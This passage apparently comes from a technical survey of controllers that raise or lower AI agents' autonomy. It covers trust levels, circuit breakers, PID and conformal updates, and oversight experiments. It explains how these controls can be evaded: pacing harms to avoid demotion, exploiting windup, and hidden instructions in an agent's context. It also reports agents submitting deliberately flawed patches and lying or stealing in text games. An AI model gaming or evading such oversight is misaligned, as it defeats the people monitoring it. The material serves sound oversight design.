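1. Restriction: if the score has fallen by more than 0.10 since the previous interval, the agent drops at once to the level that matches the new score, or stays where it is if it is already lower. The counter used for promotions returns to zero.
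2. Promotion: otherwise, if the score is high enough for the next level, the counter goes up by one. When it reaches three, the agent rises one level and the counter returns to zero.
3. Hold: otherwise the level stays the same and the counter returns to zero.

An agent with trust of 0.70, stability of 0.75 and risk of 0.20 has a score of 0.35 + 0.225 − 0.04 = 0.535, so it starts at level 3. If the score suddenly falls to 0.24, the fall of 0.295 exceeds 0.10 and the agent drops straight to level 1. Promotions, by contrast, always go one level at a time.

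If the score instead falls by the same amount in eight equal steps, each step is about 0.037, so the restriction case never applies. The score is also too low for a promotion, so TRAP holds the level every time. The agent ends with a score of 0.24 and level 3 authority. Even three equal steps of 0.098 would avoid a demotion.

The numbers also make the top level almost unreachable. With full trust, full stability and no risk, the score is 0.80, but promotion to level 5 requires 0.85. An agent can hold level 5 only if it starts with a perfect score.

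### What happened in the simulation

The researchers tested TRAP on 100 synthetic traces, each with 100 successive values for trust, stability and risk. A simulator generated the traces from random draws, without running an AI agent. At interval 40, trust fell by 0.20 to 0.40 and stability by 0.10 to 0.25, while risk jumped from at most 0.30 to at least 0.60. Conditions began to improve at interval 60. They mainly compared TRAP with a symmetric policy that uses the same score and promotion test, but also requires three consecutive scores at least 0.05 below the band before it moves the agent down one level.

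After the sudden fall, TRAP demoted the agent in the same interval, and the symmetric policy did so two intervals later. The researchers also counted intervals of excess authority, in which the agent held a higher level than the one matching its score. Over the 20 bad intervals, TRAP averaged 0.8 intervals of excess authority and the symmetric policy averaged 9.8. Part of the symmetric policy's figure comes from its safety margin. At a score of 0.32, for example, the policy leaves an agent at level 2 by design, but the measure counts this as excess.

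TRAP also recovered sooner, after an average of 10.7 intervals against 17.1 for the symmetric policy. However, "recovery" here means the first promotion after conditions start to improve, which may leave the agent well below its old level. Both policies apply the same promotion test to the same traces, so TRAP can promote earlier only when it has the agent at a lower level, where promotion requires a lower score. After a fall to 0.32, TRAP puts the agent at level 1, where the next promotion needs a score of 0.40, while the symmetric policy leaves it at level 2, where the next promotion needs 0.55. TRAP promoted the agent earlier on 34 traces and at the same time on 65, and on the remaining trace only TRAP promoted it. The shorter recovery time reflects TRAP's larger demotions, and the experiment did not measure how long agents took to regain their original authority.

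Earlier promotions also happened at lower levels of trust. After the bad period, 55.5% of TRAP's promotions happened while trust was still below 0.60, compared with 48.0% of the symmetric policy's. The researchers chose 0.60 for the evaluation and do not claim that it marks a real boundary.

The rule worked less well with a noisy signal. In one variant, TRAP used only the risk estimate, which the simulator resampled at every interval. The agent then changed level about six times per trace instead of three, and 24% of its promotions came during the bad period. A rule that demotes an agent after one reading needs a signal that rarely falls far enough by chance to trigger a demotion.

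The researchers later spread the same deterioration over several intervals. The table gives the average number of bad intervals, out of 20, in which each policy left the agent with too much authority.

| How conditions worsened | Level never changes | Symmetric policy | TRAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 19.9 | 9.8 | 0.8 |
| Over 5 intervals | 19.1 | 10.1 | 18.9 |
| Over 10 intervals | 17.9 | 10.3 | 18.2 |
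| Over 20 intervals | 15.4 | 9.9 | 15.9 |

When the decline was gradual, TRAP did about as well as leaving the agent's level unchanged. In the five-interval version, it demoted the agent on four traces, each of which still contained one fall of more than 0.10. It demoted the agent on no traces in the slower versions. TRAP's figure shrinks in the last row only because a slower decline takes longer to bring the score below the agent's level. The researchers had predicted the opposite trend and reported that they were wrong.

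In the refund shop, this weakness would let a fraud ring add a few false claims each day without ever triggering the restriction case, and an attacker who knew the rule could pace the claims to avoid it. The weakness also shows how much the results depend on the choice of test inputs, since the original experiments included only sudden falls.

The paper suggests adding a second trigger that responds to how low the score is, but nobody has tested this. If TRAP also used the symmetric policy's demotion test, the agent in the eight-step example would drop to level 2 at the fifth step and to level 1 one interval after the decline ended. TRAP would still respond at once to a sudden fall. A smaller gap would remain, because a score could settle just below a band edge, inside the margin, without causing a demotion.

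### Same condition, different level

Suppose the agent that fell to level 1 recovers completely and its score returns to 0.535. Three such scores move it up to level 2, where it stays because promotion to level 3 requires 0.55. It started at level 3 with this same score, and an identical agent whose score never dropped is still there.

Every rule with hysteresis is path dependent to some degree, meaning that the agent's level depends on its history as well as its present condition. Under the shop's thresholds of 0.5% and 1.5%, an agent with a harm rate of 1% may hold either level, depending on which one it held before.

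To measure the effect in TRAP, the researchers built different histories that ended in the same trust, stability and risk. In all 50 end conditions they tried, they found agents three levels apart. In one case, two agents with a score of 0.536 held levels 0 and 3. The paper warns that such differences may persist. Under the published rule, if the score stayed constant, this difference would shrink to one level, because the lower agent would climb to level 2 within a few intervals and stop there.

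In ordinary simulated traces, 46% to 69% of the conditions that occurred more than once appeared at two or more levels of authority, depending on how finely the researchers grouped the conditions. Some of this occurred because a level persisted within one episode.

Path dependence can be reasonable, since a recent failure may justify caution even after the readings recover. But it means an auditor cannot infer an agent's condition from its level. The shop should record the score and the reason for the last change next to the level, and it may want a person to review any agent that has long stayed below the level that matches its score.

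### Leaving promotion to people

Some designs automate only demotion. *The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) rates each of an agent's skills separately on four tiers. In the lowest tier, the agent only observes. In the second, it writes drafts in isolation, and a supervisor reviews all of them. In the third, it prepares real outputs, which take effect only after a person approves them. In the highest, it acts alone under monitoring.

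Their main measure is the correction rate $\rho$, the share of a batch of outputs that a person had to correct. After the observation stage, a promotion requires that

$$\rho_t < \rho_{t-3} \quad\text{and}\quad \rho_t \le \tau$$

where $t$ numbers the batches and $\tau$ is the highest acceptable rate. If the organisation has a validated quality score, enough outputs must also pass it. Finally, a person must authorise the promotion, and the system records who did. Demotion needs no person. It happens when the correction rate passes a limit or when the agent is too uncertain about unfamiliar inputs. The system uses a rate over many outputs for this so that ordinary variation does not make the tier oscillate. To return, the skill must meet all the conditions again and get a new authorisation.

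Read literally, the requirement for improvement blocks the best agents from promotion. A skill that needed no corrections three batches ago and needs none now can't be promoted, because its correction rate has not fallen. An organisation using the rule would need an exception for correction rates that are already very low.

A low correction rate can also mean that the reviewer has stopped paying attention, so Weber and Taneja recommend occasionally planting known errors to check. The problem is worse in the highest tier, where people step in only for exceptions and the correction rate counts only the mistakes that somebody happens to notice. In *The Agentic Company OS*, Larsen and Moghaddam (2026) include a level that would help, at which the agent acts alone and a person checks a sample of its work. They too let an automatic controller lower a skill's level but never raise it, and they forbid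 language models to edit the record of levels. Their position paper does not specify how outcomes should change a level in less severe cases.

People may be better at authorising promotions than at approving single actions, because a promotion is rare and comes with evidence to read. Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code approve nearly every individual action but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. This comparison is only suggestive, because plans may contain more to object to. The pilot study in *The Digital Apprentice* does not settle the question either. It used a judge model to score answers to between 40 and 60 prompts per condition, and it never moved an agent between tiers.

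*Soei* (2026), a proposal for coding agents, instead promotes an agent to a level for one class of tasks when its results on a fixed set of reference tasks meet that level's requirements. The agent loses the level automatically if its results get worse when the tests run again, for example after a model upgrade. The tests can catch a bad upgrade before the agent does real work with it, but only for faults that the reference tasks exercise.

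### Circuit breakers

A circuit breaker cuts something off when too much goes wrong in a short time. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026) describes breakers for AI agents that repair faults in Microsoft's Azure cloud network. The agents have five levels of autonomy, from only giving advice to revising their own procedures. To be promoted, an agent must do well over a minimum period on several measures, including its success rate, how often the system has to undo its changes, and how often people override it.

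If the agent fails too often on one category of incident, a breaker lowers its level for that category only. A global breaker can return the whole system to giving advice if failures rise across all categories. Frequent overrides by people also trigger a review and may lead to a demotion.

Separate breakers let the agent keep its authority in other areas when it performs badly in one. Suppose 50 of the shop's 1,000 daily refund cases involve gift cards, and the agent gets ten of those and five of the other 950 wrong. Its overall harm rate is 1.5%, so a single breaker with a 1% threshold would send every refund to the clerk. A separate breaker for gift cards would send only those 50.

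Small categories, however, need a different threshold. With 50 cases a day, one wrong refund is a rate of 2%, and an agent with a true harm rate of 1% makes at least one such mistake on about 40% of days. If the breaker trips at three wrong refunds in a day, that agent would trip it only about once in 70 days. An agent with the gift-card error rate of 20% would still trip it almost every day.

Malik reports that the system resolves over 90% of well-understood incidents without a person, takes unnecessary action in under 5% of cases, and has had no critical incidents. These are the company's own figures from real operation, which is unusual in this field. But Malik gives no thresholds or case counts and does not compare the system with and without breakers, so it is unclear how much the breakers contributed.

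Operators can also apply the same principle manually. AWS's *AGENTREL06-BP05 Implement dynamic capability toggling* advises them to build switches that disable one tool or feature while the rest of the agent keeps working. Each capability needs a defined fallback, and operators should track how often the agent uses that fallback, because a rising rate can reveal that the capability is getting worse.

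### Gears

*Managed Autonomy at Runtime* (Ramaswamy and Wang, 2026) divides an agent's authority into five gears, including observing, suggesting, planning and executing. Certain events trigger a fallback, and the system permits only actions whose estimated utility is high enough. Ramaswamy and Wang present the design as suitable for robots and for software agents built on language models.

Their proofs for a single agent cover execution safety, eventual stabilisation and the completeness of the fallbacks, among other properties. They also prove that the system is equivalent to a Markov decision process, a model in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action. In this process, the gear restricts the available actions. For groups of agents, they prove that no collisions will occur under stated assumptions.

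The experiment used a simulated assembly cell with three robot arms. The researchers took the fault sizes from measurements by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and ran 10,000 episodes. The system detected 99.6% of anomalies, compared with 2.1% for a single-agent baseline, and detected them 3.5 times faster. The baseline was easy to beat because it missed almost every anomaly, and the detection rate does not measure whether the system changed levels of authority at the right times.

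None of these numbers comes from a language-model agent. The proofs could still apply to one, but only if it satisfies their assumptions, which is harder to establish for software that reads emails than for a robot arm. An arm's state is mostly its position and speed, but a language model's next action can depend on anything in its context, including an instruction an attacker hid in a document, so its state would have to include all of that text.

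### An automatic return to human approval in practice

Unlike TRAP, Claude Code has one trigger for bursts of blocked actions and another for slow accumulation. It automatically returns to manual approval after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session. If the classifier blocked 5% of actions at random, it would take more than 8,000 actions on average to reach three blocks in a row, but only about 400 to reach 20 in total.

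The fallback is probably uncommon. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto contained a blocked action, so even fewer can have had three in a row.

The agent regains autonomy much more quickly than in the other designs. Automatic mode resumes when the user approves the action the agent is asking about. According to Anthropic's documentation, users can also switch to automatic mode at any time with a keyboard shortcut, without a confirmation prompt. A person authorises the promotion, as in *The Digital Apprentice*, but nobody has to show that the agent has improved.

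The designers also had to decide what happens when a measurement or a person is missing. If the server that checks an action returns no verdict, Claude Code denies the action. If actions are repeatedly blocked in a session that runs without a user, the session ends because nobody is there to approve them. The refund shop needs similar rules for evenings when the auditors are ill. If a day with no audit were treated as a day without harms, it would count towards a promotion, so it is safer to leave both the level and the count of good days unchanged.

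## Tuning a limit to hold harm at a target rate

When a limit can move in small steps, as the refund limit can, the controller can aim at a harm rate directly instead of waiting for the rate to cross a threshold. Engineers most often do this with a PID controller, which adds up three responses to the error: one proportional to its present size, one to its running total (the integral) and one to its latest change (the derivative). For the refund shop,

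$$L_{k+1} = L_0 + K_P\,e_k + K_I\sum_{i=0}^{k} e_i + K_D\,(e_k - e_{k-1})$$

where $e_k$ is the target minus the harm rate on day $k$, $L_0$ is the starting limit, and each $K$ is a gain.

### Proportional, integral and derivative action

Suppose the fraud ring has raised the harm rate to 1.8% at a limit of €50, and each euro cut from the limit lowers the rate by 0.05 percentage points. The shop would then need to lower the limit to €34 to bring the rate back to 1%.

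Proportional action alone doesn't bring the harm rate down to the target. With a gain of €10 per percentage point, the controller first cuts the limit to €42. The rate falls to 1.4%, the error halves, and the controller reverses half of the cut. After a few more days, the limit settles at about €44.70 and the harm rate at 1.53%. The cut would disappear if the error reached zero, so some error always remains, though a larger gain makes it smaller.

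With integral action alone and the same gain, the limit goes from €50 to €42, €38, €36 and €35, and approaches €34. Once the error is zero, the running total stops changing, and so does the limit. The shop has been using this rule from the start, because adding a multiple of each day's error to the previous limit gives the same result as adding the same multiple of their running total to the starting limit.

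Derivative action responds early. If the rate jumps from 1% to 1.4% overnight, a derivative gain of €10 takes an extra €4 off the limit before the total has built up. But it responds just as strongly to chance. The daily count of wrong refunds varies by about three, and the difference between two days' counts by about 4.5, so this term would typically move the limit by more than €4 a day even when the underlying rate had not changed. For counts of rare harms, it is usually better to leave derivative action out.

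*Dynamic Governance of Multi-LLM Agent Systems for Collaborative Conversational Outcomes* (Liss, Desmond and Gil Gallego, 2026) used all three terms to steer a conversation between two language models. One model played a chatbot on a financial firm's website, and the other played a visitor reluctant to speak to an adviser. After each turn, the visitor model reported its resistance on a scale from 1 to 5, and the controller compared this with a target. The proportional gain rose when the system was unsure what the visitor wanted and as the conversation went on, a technique called gain scheduling. Across 60,425 simulated visits, the full system persuaded 78.1% of visitors to contact an adviser, compared with 46.1% for a chatbot with only a prompt.

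These figures are weak evidence about the PID controller. Liss and colleagues attribute 97% of the variance between their test factors to a different component, which chooses the content that the chatbot offers. The controller also restricts the score that the visitor model may report on the next turn, so once resistance has begun to fall, the model can't report a higher score. That is like letting the refund controller cap the number of wrong refunds that the auditors may find. The researchers stress that they have not calibrated the controller on real people.

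### The conformal update

The refund controller acts once a day on a rate. A conformal controller can instead act after every decision. It adjusts a conservatism setting $\lambda$, which rises as the limit tightens:

$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta\,(\ell_t - \alpha)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the target, $\eta$ the gain, and $\ell_t$ the loss at step $t$, which is 1 if the decision caused a harm and 0 if it didn't. (The loss can also take values in between for partial harms.)

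With a gain of 0.1 and a target of 0.05, each harmful step raises $\lambda$ by 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.095. Each harmless step lowers it by 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005, so 19 harmless steps undo one harmful step. If exactly one step in every 20 is harmful, which is the 5% target, $\lambda$ ends each 20-step cycle where it began. It rises over time if the harm rate is above the target and falls if the rate is below it.

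To use this rule, the refund shop could set its limit to €50 × (1 − λ), or to zero once λ reaches 1. At a target of 1% and a gain of 0.1, each wrong refund would lower the limit by €4.95, and each harmless decision would raise it by €0.05.

Applying the update repeatedly from a starting value $\lambda_0$ gives

$$\lambda_T = \lambda_0 + \eta\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}(\ell_t - \alpha)$$

so the setting depends on the running total of all past errors, which makes this integral control. The names in the literature can confuse readers here. Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani (2023), in *Conformal PID Control for Time Series Prediction*, list the same update under proportional control, since each step is proportional to the latest error, but they also prove that it is a "pure linear integrator".

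### Why the average stays near the target

The proof that this rule controls the average loss takes only a few lines. Dividing the last equation by $\eta T$ and rearranging it gives

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\ell_t = \alpha + \frac{\lambda_T - \lambda_0}{\eta T}$$

This is only algebra, so it holds for any sequence of losses. The intermediate values of $\lambda$ cancel in a telescoping sum. The average loss can stay above the target only if $\lambda$ keeps rising.

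Now suppose that there is some setting $\lambda_{\text{safe}}$ at or above which the agent causes no harm. Above it, every step is clean and $\lambda$ falls. A single step can raise $\lambda$ by at most $\eta$, so if $\lambda$ starts below $\lambda_{\text{safe}}$, it can never exceed $\lambda_{\text{safe}} + \eta$. Putting this ceiling into the equation gives

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\ell_t \;\le\; \alpha + \frac{(\lambda_{\text{safe}} - \lambda_0)/\eta + 1}{T}$$

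The numerator of the last term is the fixed number of harms that the bound allows beyond the target. For the shop, with $\lambda_0 = 0$, $\lambda_{\text{safe}} = 1$ and a gain of 0.1, this number is 11. The bound therefore allows 10 + 11 = 21 wrong refunds over 1,000 cases (2.1%) and 111 over 10,000 cases (1.11%). A gain of 0.5 would reduce the extra harms allowed from 11 to three, but each wrong refund would then lower the limit by almost €25.

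The proof makes no assumptions about how the agent works, so it applies even if the agent is a language model that nobody understands, its supplier replaces it overnight, and its customers try to defeat the controller. Nor does harm have to fall steadily as the limit tightens. The agent that paid in instalments caused more harms at lower limits, but at a limit of zero it could pay nothing without a signature. If the clerk refused the false claims, the guarantee on average harm would therefore still hold. However, the agent would lose autonomy, because the controller would repeatedly drive the limit down to zero.

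The proof requires that the controller receives the losses and that some setting keeps harm at or below the target. The shop may not have such a setting. Suppose 1.8% of the agent's proposals are wrong and the clerks, like Anthropic's testers, stop only 13.6% of the bad ones. Even if the clerks review every refund, 1.56% of decisions cause harm. No setting then meets the 1% target, so $\lambda$ rises without bound and the guarantee no longer holds.

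### From prediction sets to decisions

The update comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that puts a range around a forecast so that the true value falls outside the range at a chosen rate. The classic version assumes exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the past and future cases is equally likely. Stock prices and many other series violate this assumption because their behavior changes over time.

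Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, removed the assumption by widening the range after each miss and narrowing it slightly after each success. A range that includes every possible value can never miss, so forecasting always has a safe setting. Their bound on the gap between the actual and the target miss rate is

$$\frac{\max(\alpha_1,\, 1-\alpha_1) + \gamma}{\gamma\,T}$$

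where $\alpha_1$ is the initial setting and $\gamma$ the gain. With the values they used for stock volatility, $\alpha_1 = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.005$, this comes to 181/T. The bound therefore needs 18,100 daily forecasts, or about 72 years of trading, to pin the miss rate down to within one percentage point. In their tests the method did far better than that. Over two-year windows, the miss rate stayed about as close to the target as chance allows, even for the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. The bound describes the worst case, which real data seldom approach.

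*Conformal Decision Theory* (Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2023) applied the update to decisions. A robot crossing a busy square needs accurate position ranges only for pedestrians who might get in its way, so the method adjusts the weight that the robot's planner gives to keeping its distance from people. (In the paper, unlike here, larger values of $\lambda$ usually mean bolder decisions.) The safety condition, called "eventually safe", allows the cautious setting $K$ steps to take effect, because a moving robot can't change course at once. In the bound, the 1 in the allowance becomes $K$.

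In tests of the planner on recorded pedestrian movements, the robot avoided collisions when the gain was high enough for it to react to people nearby, and hit people when the gain was close to zero. The theorem holds for any positive gain because a tiny gain makes the allowance enormous, so a designer has to choose the gain by testing.

Angelopoulos and colleagues replaced the derivative term with a second model that predicts the next error, and tested it on four-week forecasts of COVID-19 deaths in California. Over ten weeks in the winter of 2020–21, the ranges from the official US forecast missed the actual count eight times, though they were meant to miss only one time in five. The corrected ranges missed three times, largely because the second model had learned from forecast errors in other states. The long-run guarantee holds even if the second model is poor, as long as its output stays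 within fixed bounds. The refund shop could use such a term to lower the limit before a season when fraud usually rises.

### Calibrated Collective Oversight

A designer who puts a weight $\lambda$ on estimated risk has to find a good value for it. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, let the conformal update find it. In their method, Calibrated Collective Oversight, several overseers score each action that the agent is considering, as well as a designated fallback. The overseers are usually weaker models than the agent. The penalty for an action $a$ in situation $s$ is

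$$\Delta(s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{N}\big|\,q_i(s,a) - q_i(s,a_0)\,\big|$$

where $q_i$ is the score from overseer $i$ and $a_0$ is the fallback. The system then picks the action with the highest value of $U(s,a) - \lambda\,\Delta(s,a)$, where $U$ is the agent's own estimate of how useful the action is.

Suppose the refund agent assigns a value of 0.8 to paying at once and 0.3 to its fallback, handing the case to the clerk. Three overseers score the payment 0.6, 0.7 and 0.4, and the handover 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9. The penalty for paying is 0.2 + 0 + 0.5 = 0.7, so the agent hands the case over once $\lambda$ reaches 0.5/0.7, or about 0.71. With a gain of 0.1 and a target of 5%, it takes eight harms in a row to raise $\lambda$ from zero to that level. Because the formula uses absolute differences, it also penalizes an action that every overseer rates as much safer than the fallback.

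Their theorem assumes a finite number of situations and actions, a fallback that never causes harm, and a penalty above zero for every other action. Then some finite value $\bar\lambda$ makes the agent choose the fallback every time, and the bound from the previous proof applies with $\bar\lambda$ in place of $\lambda_{\text{safe}}$. $\bar\lambda$ depends heavily on how well the overseers recognise harm. If their combined penalty for a harmful payment were 0.01 instead of 0.7, the agent would need $\lambda = 50$ to avoid it, and the allowance would grow to 501 harms.

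Overman and Bayati also show that the allowance can't be much smaller unless the update changes. Their example is an agent that causes harm at every step until $\lambda$ reaches a certain level. If that level is 1, the gain is 0.1 and the target is 5%, the agent causes 11 harms in a row, and the bound on harms over those 11 steps is 11.55.

The theorem also has versions for imperfect feedback. If the controller learns of each loss at most $D$ steps late, the bound becomes

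$$\alpha + \frac{(\bar\lambda - \lambda_0)/\eta + D + 1}{T}$$

The extra term fades with time, but slowly if $D$ is large. In the shop, a week's delay means 7,000 cases. After 100 days and 100,000 cases, the bound is still about 8%, against a target of 1%. (Delay can also make the limit swing widely, and an average doesn't reveal that.)

Random errors in the observed losses add $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln(1/\delta)/T}$ to the bound, where $\sigma$ measures the size of the errors and the bound holds with probability $1-\delta$. With $\sigma = 0.2$ and 1,000 steps, this adds about 1.5 percentage points at 95% confidence. The formula assumes that the errors average to zero. A judge model that misses half of all harms makes errors in one direction, so the controller would hold the observed rate at 5% while the true rate was 10%.

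### Tests with a coding agent and a text game

For the main experiment, Overman and Bayati used SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software issues. An agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches for each issue, each with a different amount of effort. About half of the most thorough patches contained a deliberate security flaw. The quickest patch was always clean and served as the fallback. Ten calls to the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 acted as overseers, and each call received the patch and four random files from the project.

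| Target | Flawed patches accepted | Issues solved | Issues solved by a random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the fallback | 0.0% | 12.0% | 12.0% |
| 1% | 1.3% | 13.0% | 12.4% |
| 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% | 13.5% |
| 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% | 15.0% |
| 20% | 17.0% | 17.7% | 17.3% |
| 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% | 18.5% |
| No oversight | 55.0% | 29.0% | 29.0% |

The controller held the rate of flawed patches close to its target, but at a target of 5%, the agent solved 14.3% of issues, less than half of what it solved without oversight.

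The last column, which is not from the paper's results, gives the expected success of a system that ignores the overseers. It picks the thorough patch at random just often enough to let through the same share of flaws, and otherwise uses the fallback. At a target of 5%, it would solve 13.5% of issues, two or three fewer out of 300 than the controller. The overseers in this test could barely tell clean patches from flawed ones. But the controller still found the right level of caution without knowing in advance how many patches had flaws, which a fixed random choice could not do.

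The researchers also raised the share of issues with a flawed patch from 20% to 80% partway through a run. The system stayed within about two percentage points of its target, while an alternative that adjusted the number of overseer votes needed to accept a patch went well above the target. This result is better evidence for the method than the table, because the table's rows for different targets all reuse a single set of patches and scores.

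The second benchmark, MACHIAVELLI, consists of text-based games in which players can get ahead by lying, stealing or hurting people. In one game, over ten runs of 100 steps each, a target of 5% led to violations in 6.2% of steps. This is 1.2 violations per run above the target, well within the bound. The agent scored 39.5 points. Without oversight, it scored 54.0 points, with violations in 21.5% of steps. With a target of 15%, it scored 55.5 points with violations in 12.7% of steps, so moderate oversight did not lower its score. Separate calls to the agent's own model identified the violations, so these rates would omit any violations the model fails to recognize.

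### How quiet periods build up a tolerance for harm

A guarantee about the average harm rate allows long periods without harm to offset bursts of harm. If the agent completes 1,000 steps without harm under the controller with a gain of 0.1 and a target of 5%, each step lowers $\lambda$ by 0.005, for a total of 5. It then takes about 53 harms in a row, each raising $\lambda$ by 0.095, to bring it back to where it started. Over all 1,053 steps the harm rate is 5.03%, and the bound still holds.

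Control engineers call this windup, which happens when an integral controller keeps adding up errors after its actuator has reached the end of its range. In the refund shop, the limit can't rise above €50, but every clean case would still lower $\lambda$ further below zero. When the fraud ring arrived, the first wrong refunds would only raise $\lambda$ back toward zero, and the limit would stay at €50 until it got there. A patient attacker could wait for $\lambda$ to fall far below zero before starting.

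A negative $\lambda$ would have a worse effect in Calibrated Collective Oversight. Subtracting a negative multiple of the penalty raises an action's score, so the agent would favour the actions the overseers object to most.

The usual remedy is clipping, which stops $\lambda$ from going below a floor:

$$\lambda_{t+1} = \max\big(0,\; \lambda_t + \eta\,(\ell_t - \alpha)\big)$$

Overman and Bayati used this version in the SWE-bench test. Clipping preserves the upper bound on harm. Each clipped step leaves $\lambda$ at least as high as the plain update would, so the sum of the steps gives

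$$\lambda_T - \lambda_0 \;\ge\; \eta\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}(\ell_t - \alpha)$$

The ceiling on $\lambda_T$ hasn't changed, and the rest of the proof goes through as before.

Clipping also makes the guarantee more useful. Because $\lambda$ is always at least zero, the bound holds from any starting point with the same allowance. If the safe setting is 1, the clipped controller permits at most 11 harms in a row at any time, while the unclipped one could permit 64 after 1,000 steps without harm.

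In return, the average may stay below the target, so the agent gets less autonomy than the target allows. With a 20% target, for example, the SWE-bench system accepted flawed patches for only 17.0% of issues.

Windup can also happen in the other direction. Suppose someone approves all the clerks' cases unread while they are away, and the agent causes 100 harms in that time. $\lambda$ rises by 9.9. At 0.001 per clean case, the shop would need about ten days of clean work after the clerks returned to bring it back down. A cap on $\lambda$ prevents this, but a cap that is too low breaks the proof, because the controller can no longer respond to every harm. A cap at $\lambda_{\text{safe}} + \eta$ is sensible because $\lambda$ never exceeds that level while the assumptions hold, so the cap takes effect only when they have failed.

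### Harms that an average does not cover

An integral controller corrects for harm below the target rate as well as above it. As long as an agent causes no harm, the controller keeps loosening the limit, up to the end of its range. Clean steps loosen the limit even if they involve no risk. If an agent always chooses the fallback, $\lambda$ falls even though nobody has learned how the agent would behave with more freedom.

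This may be acceptable for refunds, but not for an action such as deleting a customer database. The controller reacts only after a loss, so it doesn't prevent the first one, and a very low target doesn't help much. With a target of one in 100,000, the controller would need 99,999 clean steps to undo its response to a single deletion, but the database would already be gone. Overman and Bayati accept that their method is poorly suited to extremely rare catastrophes and recommend monitoring individual actions as well. The shop could, for instance, set a maximum that good performance can't raise.

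The standard loss also ignores the size of a harm. Wu, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments*, call this "severity-blindness". In the systems they study, a control program predicts whether its next action will violate a constraint. When the prediction error exceeds the safety margin, they replace the loss of 1 with

$$1 + \beta c$$

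where $c$ is the cost of any resulting violation, between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets how strongly cost counts. With $\beta = 4$ and a cost of 0.5, the loss is 3. At a gain of 0.1 and a target of 5%, the controller would respond with a change of 0.295 instead of 0.095, and 59 clean steps would be needed to undo it.

Wu and colleagues prove long-run bounds on both the frequency and the cost of violations. The refund shop could use the same idea to tighten the limit more after a wrong payment of €45 than after one of €5, but it would still be responding to a loss that had already happened.

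A guarantee also covers only the quantity that the controller counts. Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, adjusted the point at which a simulated car switches to a cautious backup policy. The car had fewer safety violations than with a fixed switching point. However, their theorem limits how often a learned estimate of safety is too optimistic, and the car could still crash while that rate was on target. They call the result a soft guarantee.

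### Calibrating a threshold once

A designer can also choose the threshold before launch and keep it fixed. *CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) does this for an agent that operates a mobile phone. A separate model gives every proposed tap or text entry a risk score between 0 and 1. The system carries out actions that score at most the threshold $\tau$. For the rest, it asks the user to confirm, makes the agent reconsider, or stops.

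To choose $\tau$, they use conformal risk control. They take $n$ actions that people have labelled as harmful or harmless and count the harmful ones that each possible threshold would let through. If $H(\tau)$ is that number, they pick the largest $\tau$ for which

$$\frac{H(\tau) + 1}{n + 1} \le \alpha$$

Adding 1 counts the next, unseen action as a harm. With 999 labelled actions and a target of 1%, the threshold may let through up to nine harmful ones. With fewer than 99 labelled actions, no threshold meets a 1% target.

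If future actions are exchangeable with the labelled ones, the probability that the next proposal is both harmful and carried out is at most 1%. The paper describes this as a limit of 1% on harmful autonomous actions, which is a stronger claim. If the system carries out only half of the proposals, the formula allows 2% of the actions it performs to be harmful.

The method also requires the loss to move in only one direction as the threshold rises. This holds here for a fixed list of proposals, since a higher threshold can only let more of them through. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) extends conformal risk control to losses without this property, and uses records from a policy known to be safe to decide how far a new policy may depart from the safe one.

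Exchangeability is difficult to achieve with an agent because its actions depend on one another, and blocking one changes what the agent proposes next. Feng, Du and colleagues reduce the problem by dividing the calibration data into blocks and reweighting it by app. If a banking app makes up 10% of the calibration data but 30% of actual use, its examples count three times as much. The reweighting corrects for a change in how often each app appears, but not for a change in how dangerous the same action is, such as when a fraud ring arrives.

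| | Calibrated once | Adjusted online |
|---|---|---|
| When people must label outcomes | Before launch | Throughout operation |
| Main assumption | Future actions are exchangeable with the labelled ones | Some setting stops the harm |
| What the guarantee covers | Expected loss on the next action | Average loss over the whole run |
| If the agent or its environment changes | The threshold stays the same and the guarantee no longer applies | The average returns towards the target after more harms |

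*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes the online guarantee as the weaker of the two because it holds only on average over the stream of data. However, it still applies after the kinds of change that invalidate the other guarantee.

The refund shop could combine the two methods, choosing the starting value of $\lambda$ from labelled cases and then adjusting it with the conformal update. If the labelled cases supported starting at 0.8 instead of 0, the allowance would fall from 11 wrong refunds to three. The agent would begin with a limit of €10, and each clean case would raise the limit by five cents.

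## Checking that the adjustment loop is stable

The conformal bound limits average harm for any positive gain, but it says nothing about how the limit moves from day to day. People call a loop "stable" when they mean any of four different things:

- The limit and the harm rate stay within some range. Software that keeps the refund limit between €0 and €50 achieves this whatever the controller does.
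- The harm rate approaches the target. Proportional control settled at 1.53% with a target of 1%, so it was steady but missed the target.
- The limit doesn't oscillate. A loop can reach its target and still swing past it several times on the way.
- The system never enters a state that the shop has ruled out as unsafe.

Control theorists usually mean some version of the first two. Shorten, Wirth and colleagues, in *Stability Criteria for Switched and Hybrid Systems*, call a system exponentially stable if its deviation $x$ from the resting point satisfies

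$$\|x(t)\| \le M e^{-\beta t}\,\|x(0)\|$$

for some $M \ge 1$ and $\beta > 0$. If $M$ is greater than 1, the deviation may grow for a while before it shrinks.

The loop can be bounded, on target and free of oscillation and still be unsafe. Suppose the shop's bank tolerates €300 a day in wrong payments. The controller brings the count down to its target of ten wrong refunds a day, and the refund limit settles at €34. If the fraudsters always claim as much as the limit allows, the shop loses €340 a day, which is €40 more than the bank tolerates.

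### How large the gain can be

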